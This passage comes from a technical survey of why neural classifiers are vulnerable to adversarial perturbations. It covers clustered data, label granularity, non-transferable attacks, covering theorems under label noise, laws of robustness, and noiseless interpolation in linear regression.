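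This theorem holds for any labels, including correct ones. The paper's experiments are less relevant to clean data because Vardi and colleagues assigned the two labels at random with equal probability, which left no true pattern to learn. Both the theorem and the experiments cover robustness only at training inputs, and the theorem requires fewer examples than dimensions.

### Clean clusters and fresh inputs

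*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to fresh inputs and larger training sets. In its model, the data form k equally likely clusters, each a Gaussian cloud around a center of length √d. The clusters are far apart, and their centers are nearly perpendicular. All inputs in a cluster have the same label, no label is wrong, and each class has a fixed share of the clusters.

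With at least k ln²d training examples, a trained network of any width classifies fresh inputs almost perfectly. Its robustness is much worse than it could be:

$$\text{trained network: fails at order }\sqrt{d/k},\qquad \text{robust network: withstands }\sqrt d/8.$$

The robust network uses one neuron for each cluster, with a negative bias that keeps it inactive on the other clusters. An adversary can then make progress only along the direction of the input's own cluster. The trained network responds to all k cluster directions at once, much like the linear classifier with weights

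$$w=\frac1d\sum_{q=1}^{k}y^{(q)}\mu^{(q)},$$

where μ^(q) is the center of cluster q and y^(q) its label. This classifier's output on a typical input is about 1 or −1, but its weight vector has length √(k/d), so a perturbation of length about √(d/k) can reverse it. Spreading a perturbation over k directions makes each part smaller by a factor of √k, but there are k parts, so together they have √k times the effect.

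Exact fitting alone does not explain this failure. When the clusters are very tight, the nearest-neighbor rule also fits every training label and classifies new inputs correctly, but changing its prediction takes a perturbation of order √d. Label noise does not explain the failure either. Frei and colleagues even limit the size of the training set, because an exponentially large one would contain examples that fall on the wrong side and act like mislabeled points.

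The theorem applies to very high dimensions. If the clusters have unit variance in every direction and exactly perpendicular centers, its conditions require d to be at least about 1.4 million, even for two clusters. Experiments in *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) suggest that the effect appears in far fewer dimensions. With ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, a network trained on two classes gave nearly equal weight to every cluster in a class.

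Li and colleagues also prove that gradient descent with small starting weights drives each neuron toward an average of its class's cluster centers within a finite training time. The resulting network again fails under perturbations of order √(d/k). But if the training labels specify the cluster and not just the class, each neuron learns a single center, and the network withstands perturbations of order √d. All labels are correct in both cases. The finer labels change which solution gradient descent finds, although some fragile networks also fit them.

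Changing the activation function can also affect whether training produces a robust network. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) replaces the ReLU with a polynomial version and shows that training on clustered data then favors robust networks. In its experiments on real datasets, shallow networks with the new activation were much more robust than ReLU networks. For clustered data with perfect labels, the remedy is therefore to change the network or the training, since there are no wrong labels to correct.

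This mechanism overlaps with the first. The direction that fools the trained network, a signed sum of the cluster centers, also predicts the class well, so it is a useful but fragile feature. Because it depends on the data and not on the particular network, the same perturbation works on many inputs and many networks. Unlike in the first mechanism, a robust alternative is just as accurate here, but training does not lead to it.

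### Representations that bring the classes closer together

Sanyal and colleagues argue in the 2020 preprint of their paper that the choice of representation can also make a classifier vulnerable. Their Theorem 2 involves no wrong labels. The inputs lie in small disks around points of the integer grid, such as (a, a) and (a, a + 1). An input's label depends on whether the coordinates of its nearest grid point have an even or odd sum.

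A straight line can separate these classes, because all the even points lie on one diagonal and all the odd points on another. The diagonals are about 0.71 apart, so a line halfway between them is about 0.35 from each. A parity rule, which finds the nearest grid point and checks whether its coordinates add up to an even number, gives the same answer until an input has moved at least 0.5 from the center of its disk. If the disks are tiny, an adversary with a budget of 0.4 can fool the line on every input but can't fool the parity rule on any. Both classifiers label every unaltered input correctly.

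The theorem covers every linear classifier that fits the training data. Above some budget γ₀, each has an adversarial risk of at least 0.0005, even as its standard risk tends to zero. Parity rules that fit enough data have no adversarial risk at budgets up to γ₀ + 1/8. The guaranteed risk for linear classifiers is only one input in 2,000, although the adversarial risk in the simple case is total. The theorem also allows γ₀ up to 0.71, which is too large for this construction because no parity rule on the grid can withstand a change of more than 0.5.

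The parity rule's boundary looks more complicated than a linear one, but the parity family is slightly simpler when measured by VC dimension, a standard measure of how many labelings a family of classifiers can produce. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that a robust boundary may look complex only because the model uses the wrong representation. A linear classifier uses an input's position in the plane, while a parity rule uses the digits of the nearest whole numbers.

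The ideal representation for real images is unknown, so Sanyal and colleagues tried to improve the learned representation by using more detailed labels. CIFAR-100 has 100 fine classes, such as individual kinds of animal, grouped into 20 coarse classes. They trained one ResNet-50 on the coarse labels and another on the fine labels, then added up the second network's outputs within each coarse class to get a coarse prediction. The fine-label network had lower adversarial error on the coarse labels at every perturbation budget they tried.

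Li and colleagues found the same pattern on two other datasets. They divided CIFAR-10 into two groups of five classes and MNIST into odd and even digits. On both, ResNet18 networks trained with all ten class labels were more robust at the two-class task than networks trained with only the two group labels.

Label noise cannot explain these gains. A picture with the wrong coarse label must also have the wrong fine label, while merging the labels removes any mistake between two fine classes in the same coarse class. The network trained on fine labels therefore had at least as many wrong labels to fit, and was still more robust. The tests are less decisive about whether representation explains the gains, because fine labels may also improve ordinary accuracy, which would lower adversarial error without any increase in robustness. Sanyal and colleagues do not separate the two effects. Still,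 the results suggest that a dataset's labels can all be correct and yet be too coarse for a network to learn robust distinctions.

### Attacks that carry no features

Nakkiran accepted the relabeling experiment but showed that not every adversarial example exploits a useful feature. PGD follows the gradient toward the target class, so it tends to add patterns that are typical of that class. Nakkiran designed an attack to avoid them. It uses ten extra networks f₁, …, f₁₀, trained on the same task from different random starting weights, and looks for a perturbed input x′ that minimizes

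$$L(f,x',t)+\frac1{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x',y),$$

where t is the target class and y the true one. The first term pushes the attacked network f toward the target. The second keeps the other networks correct, which discourages the attack from adding anything that they would all recognize as a feature of the target class.

Nakkiran tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, then repeated the relabeling experiment with the next class as the target. The table shows how often each attack worked on the original network and on a newly trained one. The last two columns show the accuracy of a network trained on the relabeled images, measured on ordinary test images, first against their true labels and then against the next class in the list.

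| Attack | Success on attacked network | Success on new network | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Built not to transfer | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The new attack is almost as effective as PGD against the original network but almost never works on another one. A network trained on the attack's relabeled images learns to associate what they visibly show with the shifted labels, and learns nothing useful about the true classes. Nakkiran calls such adversarial examples bugs, meaning that they exploit errors of a single classifier rather than properties of the data. The black-and-white squares are another example, because that task has no fragile features.

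The PGD row also qualifies the earlier result, because the network trained on these images agreed with the shifted labels more often than with the true ones. The visible content therefore had more influence than the fragile features. With an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, agreement was higher with the true labels (33.2%) than with the shifted ones (27.3%). Engstrom and colleagues reply that networks in their own experiments relied more on the fragile features. Which features have more influence evidently depends on the attack and its budget, but even 23.7% is far more than a network would score if it had learned only the visible content.

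The two sides disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Nakkiran concluded that both kinds of adversarial example exist, and that PGD mostly finds the kind that exploits features. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to rule out bugs or to blame vulnerability on the dataset alone. They claimed that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because the fragile features would remain. They also welcomed Nakkiran's attack as evidence that adversarial examples transfer between networks when they exploit shared features, since removing those features stopped the transfer.

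### Later tests of the feature account

In 2023, Ang Li and colleagues objected that fragile features are not real features of the data. *Natural Jammers* (2026) summarizes their objection as the claim that these features are shortcuts that help only in supervised training and not in other kinds of learning. This would limit the account's scope, but the account would still apply to ordinary classifiers, which learn by supervised training. *Natural Jammers* also reports that fragile features can mislead ordinary networks even on unaltered images, and identifies a set of test images on which robust networks do better. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the account to medical images.

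Adversarial vulnerability could also arise without wrong labels, from how networks store features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this to the older account by proposing that adversarial training drops non-robust features because they hurt performance under attack and interfere more with other features.

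Crawford and colleagues replicated both sides of the 2019 exchange on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on the relabeled PGD images scored 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with shifted ones, but only 11.3% and 7.8% when the attack was built not to transfer. They then tried to measure how common each kind of adversarial example is. For each attacked network, they trained four copies from different starting weights and measured how much a successful perturbation changed the copies' average output, relative to the usual difference between clean images of the two classes. A value near 1 means the perturbation altered features all the copies use, while a value near 0 indicates a bug.

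With an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, 64% of successful PGD attacks on an ordinary network had values below 0.1. This share fell to 40% at 3/255, 15% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Bugs therefore seem to matter most for the smallest perturbations, and with larger budgets PGD relies almost entirely on features. The bugs were also easy to disturb. Crawford and colleagues applied small random crops, rotations and color changes to images from the attack designed not to transfer, and about 86% returned to their original class. Under the same changes, about 95% of ordinary PGD images kept their target class.

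Crawford and colleagues also tested the effect of removing many of the bugs during training. They used sharpness-aware minimization, which searches for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. At a budget of 1/255, the share of successful attacks with values below 0.1 fell from 64% to 28%. But the average ℓ2 perturbation needed to alter the features stayed at 0.38, while adversarial training raised it to 1.61. This supports the prediction that fixing bugs leaves the fragile features unchanged.

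Crawford and colleagues also offer an explanation for why networks trained on the dataset of robust features have limited robustness. In their replication, such a network had only 2.0% accuracy at a budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. Ang Li and colleagues had taken this kind of gap as a sign that robust features are not enough. Crawford and colleagues found that about 90% of the successful attacks at this budget altered shared features, and concluded that the network had gone back to using fragile ones. A network can apparently build robust features out of fragile ones, so removing fragile features from a dataset is harder than it first appeared.

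These measurements do not show how much of the vulnerability comes from label noise. The copies learned from the same training labels as the attacked network, including the wrong ones. If they all fitted a wrong label in a similar way, an attack that exploited it would transfer and look like an attack on a feature. Crawford and colleagues' method would then count some damage from label noise as a property of the data, unless the copies learned from separately collected and labeled images.

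## Why label noise hurts at ordinary sample sizes

Adding wrong labels to the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets made networks trained on them much easier to attack, although these sets contain only 50,000 to 60,000 images. Paleka and Sanyal's covering theorem cannot explain this, because for images it requires more data than any dataset could hold. The damage must therefore depend on something the theorem leaves out. One candidate is inductive bias, because a network may extend a wrong label far beyond its training point. Another is model size, because a network with too few parameters may have no smooth way to fit the noise.

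### How far the theorem is from real datasets

An MNIST image has 784 pixel values between 0 and 1. With a budget of 0.2 under the ℓ∞ norm, the balls in the theorem are cubes of side 0.2. Five of them span each axis, so covering the unit cube takes

$$5^{784}\approx 10^{548}$$

balls. At a noise rate of 10%, the theorem then requires about 10^553 training images for 95% confidence. Paleka and Sanyal's own rougher figure is 10^784, which corresponds to ten balls along each axis instead of five.

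Real images fill only a tiny part of the cube. If they lie in a k-dimensional subspace, the covering number under the ℓ2 norm depends on k, not on the number of pixels. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, cite estimates that the effective dimension of MNIST (roughly the number of independent ways its images vary) is slightly above 10. But covering even a ten-dimensional unit cube takes nearly 10 million cubes of side 0.2, and the theorem would require about 15 billion images.

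The CIFAR-10 results allow a test that does not need the covering number. For k-dimensional data and a training set of fixed size, the theorem's condition depends on the noise rate and the budget almost entirely through the product ηρ^k. If the covering argument explained the damage, two combinations of noise and budget that give the same adversarial error should satisfy

$$\left(\frac{\rho_2}{\rho_1}\right)^k\approx\frac{\eta_1}{\eta_2}.$$

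In the experiments, seven times as much label noise let the attacker reach 80% error with a quarter of the budget. In theory, this means 4^k = 7, where k is the dimension of the data, so k is about 1.4. Paleka and Sanyal rightly call a dimension below 2 unrealistic for CIFAR-10. With ten-dimensional data, the same increase in noise would have reduced the required budget by only 18%.

This estimate of k is rough because it rests on two points read off a graph. It is probably too low, because standard error also rises with the noise and accounts for some of the 80%. But these problems would have to be very large for the true dimension to be ten or more.

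### A robust classifier that fits exponentially many noisy labels

No better proof can bring the required sample down to a realistic size for classifiers and data in general, because Paleka and Sanyal's Proposition 4, the earlier example on the d-dimensional sphere, is a counterexample. There the true label is 1 when the first coordinate x₁ exceeds 1/2, and the classifier fits 1.01^d noisy examples but is wrong only at the mislabeled ones.

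An adversary with an ℓ2 budget ρ below 1/4 can fool this classifier only on inputs that lie within ρ of a training point or of the true boundary. An input x on the sphere is within ρ of a training point z when their inner product is at least 1 − ρ²/2. Because the sphere looks the same in every direction, this is as likely as x₁ being at least 1 − ρ²/2. Adding up the chances for all m training points gives

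$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{Adv},\rho}(f)\le m\,\Pr\left[x_1\ge 1-\tfrac{\rho^2}{2}\right]+\Pr\left[x_1\ge\tfrac12-\rho\right].$$

A single coordinate of a random point on the sphere is typically about 1/√d in size, so both probabilities shrink exponentially as d grows, and faster than m = 1.01^d increases. With the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the classifier can fit 19 trillion noisy examples, and the proof's bound on its adversarial risk is still below 10^−16.

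In this example, hardly any inputs have x₁ above 1/2 in high dimensions, so nearly all the data belong to one class. The same argument works for balanced data with two well-separated spheres, one for each class. The covering theorem therefore cannot be improved to a sample size polynomial in d without further assumptions about the data or the classifier.

### Dense parts of the data

An assumption about the data helps if many inputs crowd into a small space. The theorem lets one choose any set 𝒞 of inputs, as in the earlier example where a fifth of the inputs sat in one corner of the cube. To guarantee an adversarial risk of r from the fewest examples, Paleka and Sanyal look for the set that achieves

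$$\min_{\mu(\mathcal{C})\ge 4r}\;\frac{N(\mathcal{C})\log N(\mathcal{C})}{\mu(\mathcal{C})},$$

where N(𝒞) is the covering number of 𝒞. They do not know whether this problem is tractable in general. They nevertheless conclude that the theorem needs far fewer real images than the crude calculation implies. That is true compared with 10^548, but it does not bring the theorem within reach of CIFAR-10. With 50,000 images, 10% noise and 95% confidence, a set holding half of the probability would have to fit inside about 42 balls. At the budget of 0.004 from the experiments, all the images in one ball would be nearly identical, pixel by pixel. No 42 photographs come close to representing half of all the others in this sense.

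Density may matter more for data with few dimensions or many near-copies. For photographs, the missing assumption must concern the classifier.

### One wrong label can spoil a wide stretch of data

Paleka and Sanyal's Theorem 7 illustrates how inductive bias could make a few wrong labels enough to cause adversarial vulnerability. All the inputs lie on a horizontal line segment of length W in the plane, but the adversary can also move them off the line. Like the classifier on the sphere, one family of classifiers treats each wrong label as an isolated exception, so each mislabeled point makes only the inputs within ρ of it vulnerable.

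In another family, the region around each wrong label has the shape of a T. A thin stem rises from the mislabeled point to a height of ρ, where it widens into a head that extends a distance γ to each side, with γ larger than ρ. On the line itself, the wrong label still takes up a single point. But the adversary can move any input under the head straight up by ρ, and the classifier then gives the wrong label. If the exposed stretches do not overlap, the adversarial risks are

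$$\text{isolated exceptions: }\frac{2\rho\,\eta m}{W},\qquad\text{T-shaped regions: }\frac{2\gamma\,\eta m}{W},$$

where ηm is the number of wrong labels.

For example, a line of length 100 might have ten wrong labels at random places, with a budget of 0.1 and heads that extend 5 to each side. Isolated exceptions would expose at most 2% of the inputs, while the T-shaped regions would expose nearly two thirds after allowing for overlap. Both classifiers have zero standard risk if the true label is 0 everywhere. The number of wrong labels needed to expose many inputs depends on the width of the heads, so a small budget or a high dimension no longer protects the classifier.

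The published construction uses two classes, but its T-shaped classifiers predict 1 at only finitely many points on the line, so they misclassify almost every fresh input of class 1 even without an adversary. Using a single true label, as in the example above, removes this flaw and keeps the mechanism.

The theorem covers an invented family of classifiers, so it proves that such a bias would be enough but not that training produces it. Other results make the bias plausible. In Paleka and Sanyal's experiment with 50 points in three dimensions, the trained network was vulnerable almost everywhere to perturbations along the direction in which the data barely varied. The minimum-norm linear model with 100,000 weak directions provably fails under attack, even though every training point is far outside the adversary's reach.

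### How small networks have to become steep

The classifier on the sphere stores an exception for every wrong label, which takes memory. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, describe a smooth network that does something similar. Its inputs x₁, …, xₙ are random points on the sphere with labels of 1 or −1, and it uses one neuron per training point:

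$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}10\,y_i\max\left(0,\;x_i^\top x-0.9\right).$$

In high dimensions, the regions where the neurons are active do not overlap, and each contains a single training point. The network therefore fits every label, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 10 on the sphere, however many points it fits. But it uses n neurons with d weights each, or about nd parameters, while fitting the labels alone takes about one neuron for every d points, or n parameters in total. Bubeck and colleagues conjectured that a smaller network, with k neurons, must have a larger Lipschitz constant, at least of order √(n/k).

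Bubeck and Sellke proved a version for models of almost any kind, which they call the universal law of robustness. Suppose the training outputs lie between −1 and 1 and have an average noise variance of σ². A model fits below the noise level by a margin ε if its mean squared training error is at most σ² − ε. If the model has p parameters of moderate size, the law states that, with high probability,

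$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. (A sharper version divides the right side by σ.) For labels of 1 and −1 with 10% noise, σ² is 0.36, and exact fitting makes ε equal to 0.36 as well.

The law also requires the inputs to satisfy isoperimetry, which means that every function of the inputs that is not steep is nearly constant. Precisely, if f has Lipschitz constant L, then

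$$\Pr\left[|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\right]\le 2\exp\left(-\frac{dt^2}{2cL^2}\right),$$

where c is a constant. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property, at a scale where inputs have length about 1.

The proof is easiest to follow with completely random labels of 1 and −1. A function f fixed before the data are drawn has a mean at least 1 away from one of the two labels, so by isoperimetry f takes that value with probability at most about exp(−d/L²), ignoring constants. About half of the n training examples have that label, and to fit the data f must take that value on all of them, which happens with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²).

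A model class contains many functions, and any of them might fit. If there are M functions, the union bound puts the chance that at least one fits at no more than

$$\exp\left(\log M-\frac{nd}{L^2}\right).$$

For this argument, a class with p parameters of limited size behaves like a finite set of M functions, where log M is about p, up to a logarithmic factor. Fitting is therefore very unlikely unless L² is at least of order nd/p. When only some labels are noisy, Bubeck and Sellke first show that a model can fit below the noise level only if its outputs correlate with the noise, then apply the same argument to that correlation.

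This argument works even when no training point is near a new input. High dimension weakens the covering theorem but strengthens the law of robustness, because smooth functions in high dimension are closer to constant and so less able to fit noisy labels.

### What the law predicts for CIFAR-10

A ResNet18 has about 11 million parameters. With the 50,000 training images and 3,072 pixel values of CIFAR-10,

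$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}=\sqrt{\frac{50{,}000\times 3{,}072}{11{,}000{,}000}}\approx 3.7.$$

This is a weak requirement. The law applies to inputs that are typically at a distance of about 1 from their mean. For CIFAR-10 images that distance is about 14, so an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.04 after rescaling. A function with a Lipschitz constant of 3.7 can change by only 0.13 over that distance, but an attack must change it by 1 to move it from a fitted label of 1 to the boundary at 0. The law therefore does not rule out a network that fits all the noise and still withstands such an attack.

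The actual guarantee is even lower, because 3.7 leaves out the factor ε and the constants. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) proves the law with explicit constants, including a factor of 1/512. With 10% noise, the bound falls below 0.003, although Peter did not try to optimize the constants.

The number of pixels may also be the wrong dimension. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with the effective dimension, and they cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet. The next table gives the bound for both dimensions, along with the two lower bounds from Wu and colleagues. All values are for 50,000 examples and 11 million parameters, and omit ε, constants and logarithms.

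| Lower bound | Where it applies | d = 3,072 | d = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √(nd/p) | Isoperimetric inputs, p parameters | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| √(n/p) | Any bounded inputs, p parameters | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| n^(1/d) | Any bounded inputs, any model | 1.0 | 1.3 |

None of these values would force a network to be fragile. With 11 million parameters, √(nd/p) exceeds 1 only if the effective dimension is above 220.

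Researchers disagree about how many parameters a robust network needs. Bubeck and Sellke compare their law with the experiments of Mądry and colleagues on MNIST, where robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts 1 to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet they estimate 10 to 100 billion, far more than the robustly trained networks of the time had. They call this comparison highly speculative. Wu and colleagues argue that about as many parameters as training examples may be enough, and note that networks with a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly. But their smaller lower bound is only a necessary condition, so it does not prove that smaller networks suffice. Both comparisons also use robust accuracy, which the theorems do not cover.

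Limited size cannot explain why the ResNet18 in Nakkiran's experiment with black and white squares failed at a perturbation of 0.01 on almost every image. A network with one hidden layer could sum the pixels to get the true label and add one neuron for each of the 1,000 or so wrong labels. Each of these neurons would respond to the random pixel shifts in one mislabeled image. The shifts in different images are almost perpendicular, so the neuron would stay inactive on all the others, and a perturbation of 0.01 would be too small to activate it. Such a network needs about 3 million parameters, and the ResNet18 had more than three times as many. The ResNet18's architecture and training must have led it to a fragile solution.

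Adding parameters isn't enough to make some simpler models robust either. According to Peter's summary of work by Simone Bombari and colleagues, random-features models, which train only the last layer of a network, stay non-robust by their measure of sensitivity however many parameters they have. Some neural tangent kernel models, however, become robust once the number of parameters p reaches about nd.

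### Why a steep function can still be robust

Even a very large Lipschitz constant would not prove that a classifier is vulnerable, because the classifier may be steep near only a few inputs. The output of the classifier on the sphere jumps at every mislabeled training point, which makes it infinitely steep there, but it is still robust on almost every input. Bubeck and Sellke acknowledge that a function can fit noisy data while its average squared slope is exponentially small. They call the relation between their law and error on new inputs under attack a "fantastic open problem".

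For classifiers there is also the problem of scale already seen in linear models: multiplying a network's score by ten makes it ten times as steep but leaves every prediction unchanged. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore replace the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, S(f). They consider a finite set of classifiers and let p be the logarithm of its size, which corresponds roughly to a number of parameters. If p is at least n and a classifier's training error is lower by ε than the best achievable error on fresh noisy data, they prove that

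$$S(f)\;\lesssim\;\frac1\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}}$$

under isoperimetry and some regularity conditions. (When the dimension is low or p is close to n, a term of order √(log(1/ε)/d) can take over.)

The average distance from an input to the decision boundary, S(f), is more closely related to adversarial risk. If an input is less than ρ from the boundary, an adversary with budget ρ can change its predicted class, so either the old prediction or the new one is wrong. By Markov's inequality, the adversarial risk is then at least 1 − S(f)/ρ. A small average distance would therefore guarantee a large adversarial risk at any budget well above that distance.

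But isoperimetry alone makes the average distance small. Suppose a classifier predicts each class on half of the inputs. The distance from an input to the region of class 0 is a smooth function, so isoperimetry makes it nearly constant. Since it is zero on half of the inputs, its average can only be of order 1/√d. The same holds for class 1. Every balanced classifier, including the true one, therefore has an average distance of this order, whatever its size and whether or not it fits noise. The new law can be informative only for other kinds of data, such as separate clusters with one class each. von Berg and colleagues note that their approach extends to mixtures of isoperimetric distributions, which include such clusters.

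Their experiments do support a link between network size and robustness. Among fully connected networks trained to at least 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, wider ones had a larger average distance to the decision boundary, as estimated by attacks. But the experiments used the original labels, so they don't show whether the narrower networks were less robust because they fit wrong labels or for some other reason.

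More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, try to connect the law to error on fresh inputs directly. For a regression function with Lipschitz constant L that fits below the noise level by ε, they prove that squared error under attack is higher on fresh data than on the training data by at least

$$\sigma^2-\left(\sqrt{\sigma^2-\varepsilon}+L\rho\right)^2.$$

The guaranteed gap is largest when the budget is zero, where it equals ε, because fitted noise does not help to predict new noise. The gap shrinks as L or ρ increases, so this result does not show that steep functions are vulnerable. More and colleagues show that an attack does not immediately close the ordinary gap between training and test error, but they leave open whether fitting noise makes the attack more damaging.

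### The conjecture for networks with one hidden layer

Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that restricting the classifier to a small network removes the need for exponentially many examples. Let f be a network with one hidden layer of k neurons that fits noisy labels exactly, with inputs in the unit cube. They propose that once the number of training examples satisfies

$$m=\tilde\Omega\left(\frac{\mathrm{poly}(k,d)}{\eta}\right),$$

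the adversarial risk is at least some constant. The notation means a polynomial in k and d, divided by the noise rate, up to logarithmic factors. They mention a similar result by Elvis Dohmatob, but in a setting where even the best classifier makes errors on a constant share of fresh data.

They modeled the conjecture on one by Bubeck and colleagues, which is now close to fully proved. Bubeck and Sellke's law implies the Bubeck conjecture for networks with weights of moderate size. Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, removes that restriction for ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations, though the bound is weaker by one logarithmic factor. A finite grid of weights can't approximate the set of networks when the weights are unlimited, so Shmalo works with the functions the networks compute. A ReLU neuron puts a crease in the function,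 and creases in different places cannot cancel. A function with Lipschitz constant L can change slope by at most 2L at a crease, so if L is moderate, the creases are too, even if the original weights were enormous. A finite grid of such functions then suffices for the proof.

The restriction to one hidden layer is necessary, because Bubeck and Sellke constructed networks with one more layer and unbounded weights that violate the law. The version without the logarithmic factor remains open for most widths, as does the general case for smooth activations.

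Shmalo's theorem bounds only the Lipschitz constant, so it does not settle Paleka and Sanyal's conjecture. On high-dimensional spheres, a network can fit each wrong label with one extra neuron, as in the construction by Bubeck and colleagues, and remain robust. If the true classifier needs only a few neurons, a network with k neurons can do this as long as the number of wrong labels, ηm, is below about k. For such data, the conjecture can therefore hold only when the sample size m exceeds roughly k/η.

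With too many examples, however, the network cannot fit the labels. A network with k ReLU neurons can produce at most about m^(Ckd) different labelings of m inputs, for some constant C, and each pattern of noisy labels has probability at most (1 − η)^m. By the union bound, once m is well above kd/η times a logarithmic factor, almost certainly no network of this size fits the labels. The conjecture then holds vacuously, because there is no network for it to apply to. Peter proves a related result for regression, that fitting below the noise level by ε takes at least about nε² parameters, and credits the observation to Wu and colleagues.

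The open range therefore runs from about k/η to kd/η examples, and realistic cases fall inside it. For example, a network with one hidden layer and 11 million parameters has about 3,600 neurons on CIFAR-10 inputs. At 10% noise, the range runs from 36,000 to about 110 million examples, which includes CIFAR-10's 50,000. Shmalo's theorem gives a lower bound on steepness throughout this range for data that meet its assumptions. However, it appears that no one has yet proved that a constant share of inputs must lie close to the steep places.

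## Does exact fitting hurt when every label is correct?

The laws of robustness assume noisy labels, because only noise forces an exactly fitting model to be steeper than the true function. In linear regression, Hao and Zhang conclude that overfitting is harmful only when there is noise. But Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, had already proved that a linear model trained on correct outputs can become more robust by stopping short of an exact fit. Both results are right, and comparing them helps separate the effect of noise from that of exact fitting.

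### Perturbations that cannot change the true answer

Donhauser and colleagues study inputs x with d independent coordinates, each normally distributed with variance 1. The true output is x^⊤θ, where the weight vector θ has length 1, and the training outputs contain no noise. There are more dimensions than training examples.

The adversary may add any δ that is no longer than ρ and perpendicular to θ. Because x^⊤θ stays the same, no allowed perturbation changes the true output. This is a linear counterpart to altering a photograph without changing what it shows. Donhauser and colleagues call the resulting quantity the robust risk:

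$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{rob},\rho}(\hat\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho,\;\delta^\top\theta=0}\left((x+\delta)^\top\hat\theta-x^\top\theta\right)^2\right].$$

The true weights have zero robust risk at every budget. A fitted model can go wrong in two ways. Its weight along θ may have the wrong size, and it may have weights in other directions, where the true model has none. Write A for the squared error along θ (the parallel error) and B for the squared length of the remaining weights (the orthogonal error). The standard risk is A + B, and the robust risk is

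$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{rob},\rho}=A+(1+\rho^2)B+\rho\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{\pi}\,B\,(A+B)}.$$

The adversary can shift the prediction by at most ρ√B, and always does so in the direction that increases the existing error. Squaring the sum of the existing error and this shift produces the last term. An adversary gains nothing from the parallel error alone, so a model's robust risk equals its standard risk when B = 0.

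### Four times as many dimensions as examples

Suppose d is large and four times the number of training examples n, and the budget is 0.4. Without noise, the minimum-norm interpolator is the projection of θ onto the space that the training inputs span. That space has a quarter of all the dimensions and points in a random direction, so the projection keeps about a quarter of the squared length of θ. Its component along θ is then also 1/4, which gives

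$$A=\left(1-\tfrac14\right)^2=0.5625,\qquad B=\tfrac14-\left(\tfrac14\right)^2=0.1875.$$

The interpolator's standard risk is 0.75, and its robust risk is about 1.02. Under attack, it therefore does slightly worse than a model that always predicts zero, which has a robust risk of exactly 1.

Halving all the interpolator's weights makes it predict only half of each training output, so it no longer fits the data. Its standard risk rises to about 0.81, but its robust risk falls to about 0.94. The table compares these models with ridge regression at a penalty κ of 3.5, which is close to the best penalty for this budget.

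| Model | Parallel error A | Orthogonal error B | Standard risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm interpolator | 0.563 | 0.188 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| Same weights, halved | 0.766 | 0.047 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Ridge regression, κ = 3.5 | 0.766 | 0.051 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Always zero | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Reducing every weight of the interpolator by 10% lowers the robust risk from 1.02 to 0.99 and raises the standard risk only from 0.750 to 0.7525. The interpolator's original scale gives the lowest standard risk, so shrinking the weights slightly barely affects that risk, but it reduces the adversary's contribution roughly in proportion. Some shrinking therefore improves robustness at any budget above zero, although the best amount depends on the budget.

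Donhauser and colleagues argue that ridge regression helps because the orthogonal error falls faster than the parallel error rises. This is true of the lengths of the two errors. For example, halving the weights shortens the orthogonal part from 0.43 to 0.22 and lengthens the parallel part from 0.75 to 0.875. But the squared parallel error, A, rises by more than the squared orthogonal error, B, falls, so standard risk gets worse.

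Donhauser and colleagues' theorem gives the limits of both risks for every ridge penalty, with or without noise, as the number of examples n and the dimension d grow in a fixed ratio. Simulations with 1,000 training examples closely matched these limits. The best penalty increased with the ratio of dimensions to examples. Since ridge regression behaves much like gradient descent stopped early, they take the result as support for early stopping too.

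The gain is small, and none of these models is good. A standard risk of 0.75 means the interpolator fails to explain three quarters of the variation in the true output, so this is not an example of benign overfitting. The data contain too little information to determine θ.

### Why Hao and Zhang reach a different conclusion

Hao and Zhang call noiseless interpolation robust because it never lengthens the weights. Their claim about length holds in the example, where the interpolator's weight vector has length 0.5, half that of θ.

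The disagreement arises partly because the adversaries are allowed different perturbations. Hao and Zhang's adversary may move the input in any direction, including along θ, so even the true model has an adversarial risk of ρ², or 0.16 here. The interpolator's shorter weights look safe by that standard. The adversary in the robust risk cannot exploit the true model at all, so any weight in a direction orthogonal to θ is a new weakness. A projection can create such weights while shortening the weight vector overall.

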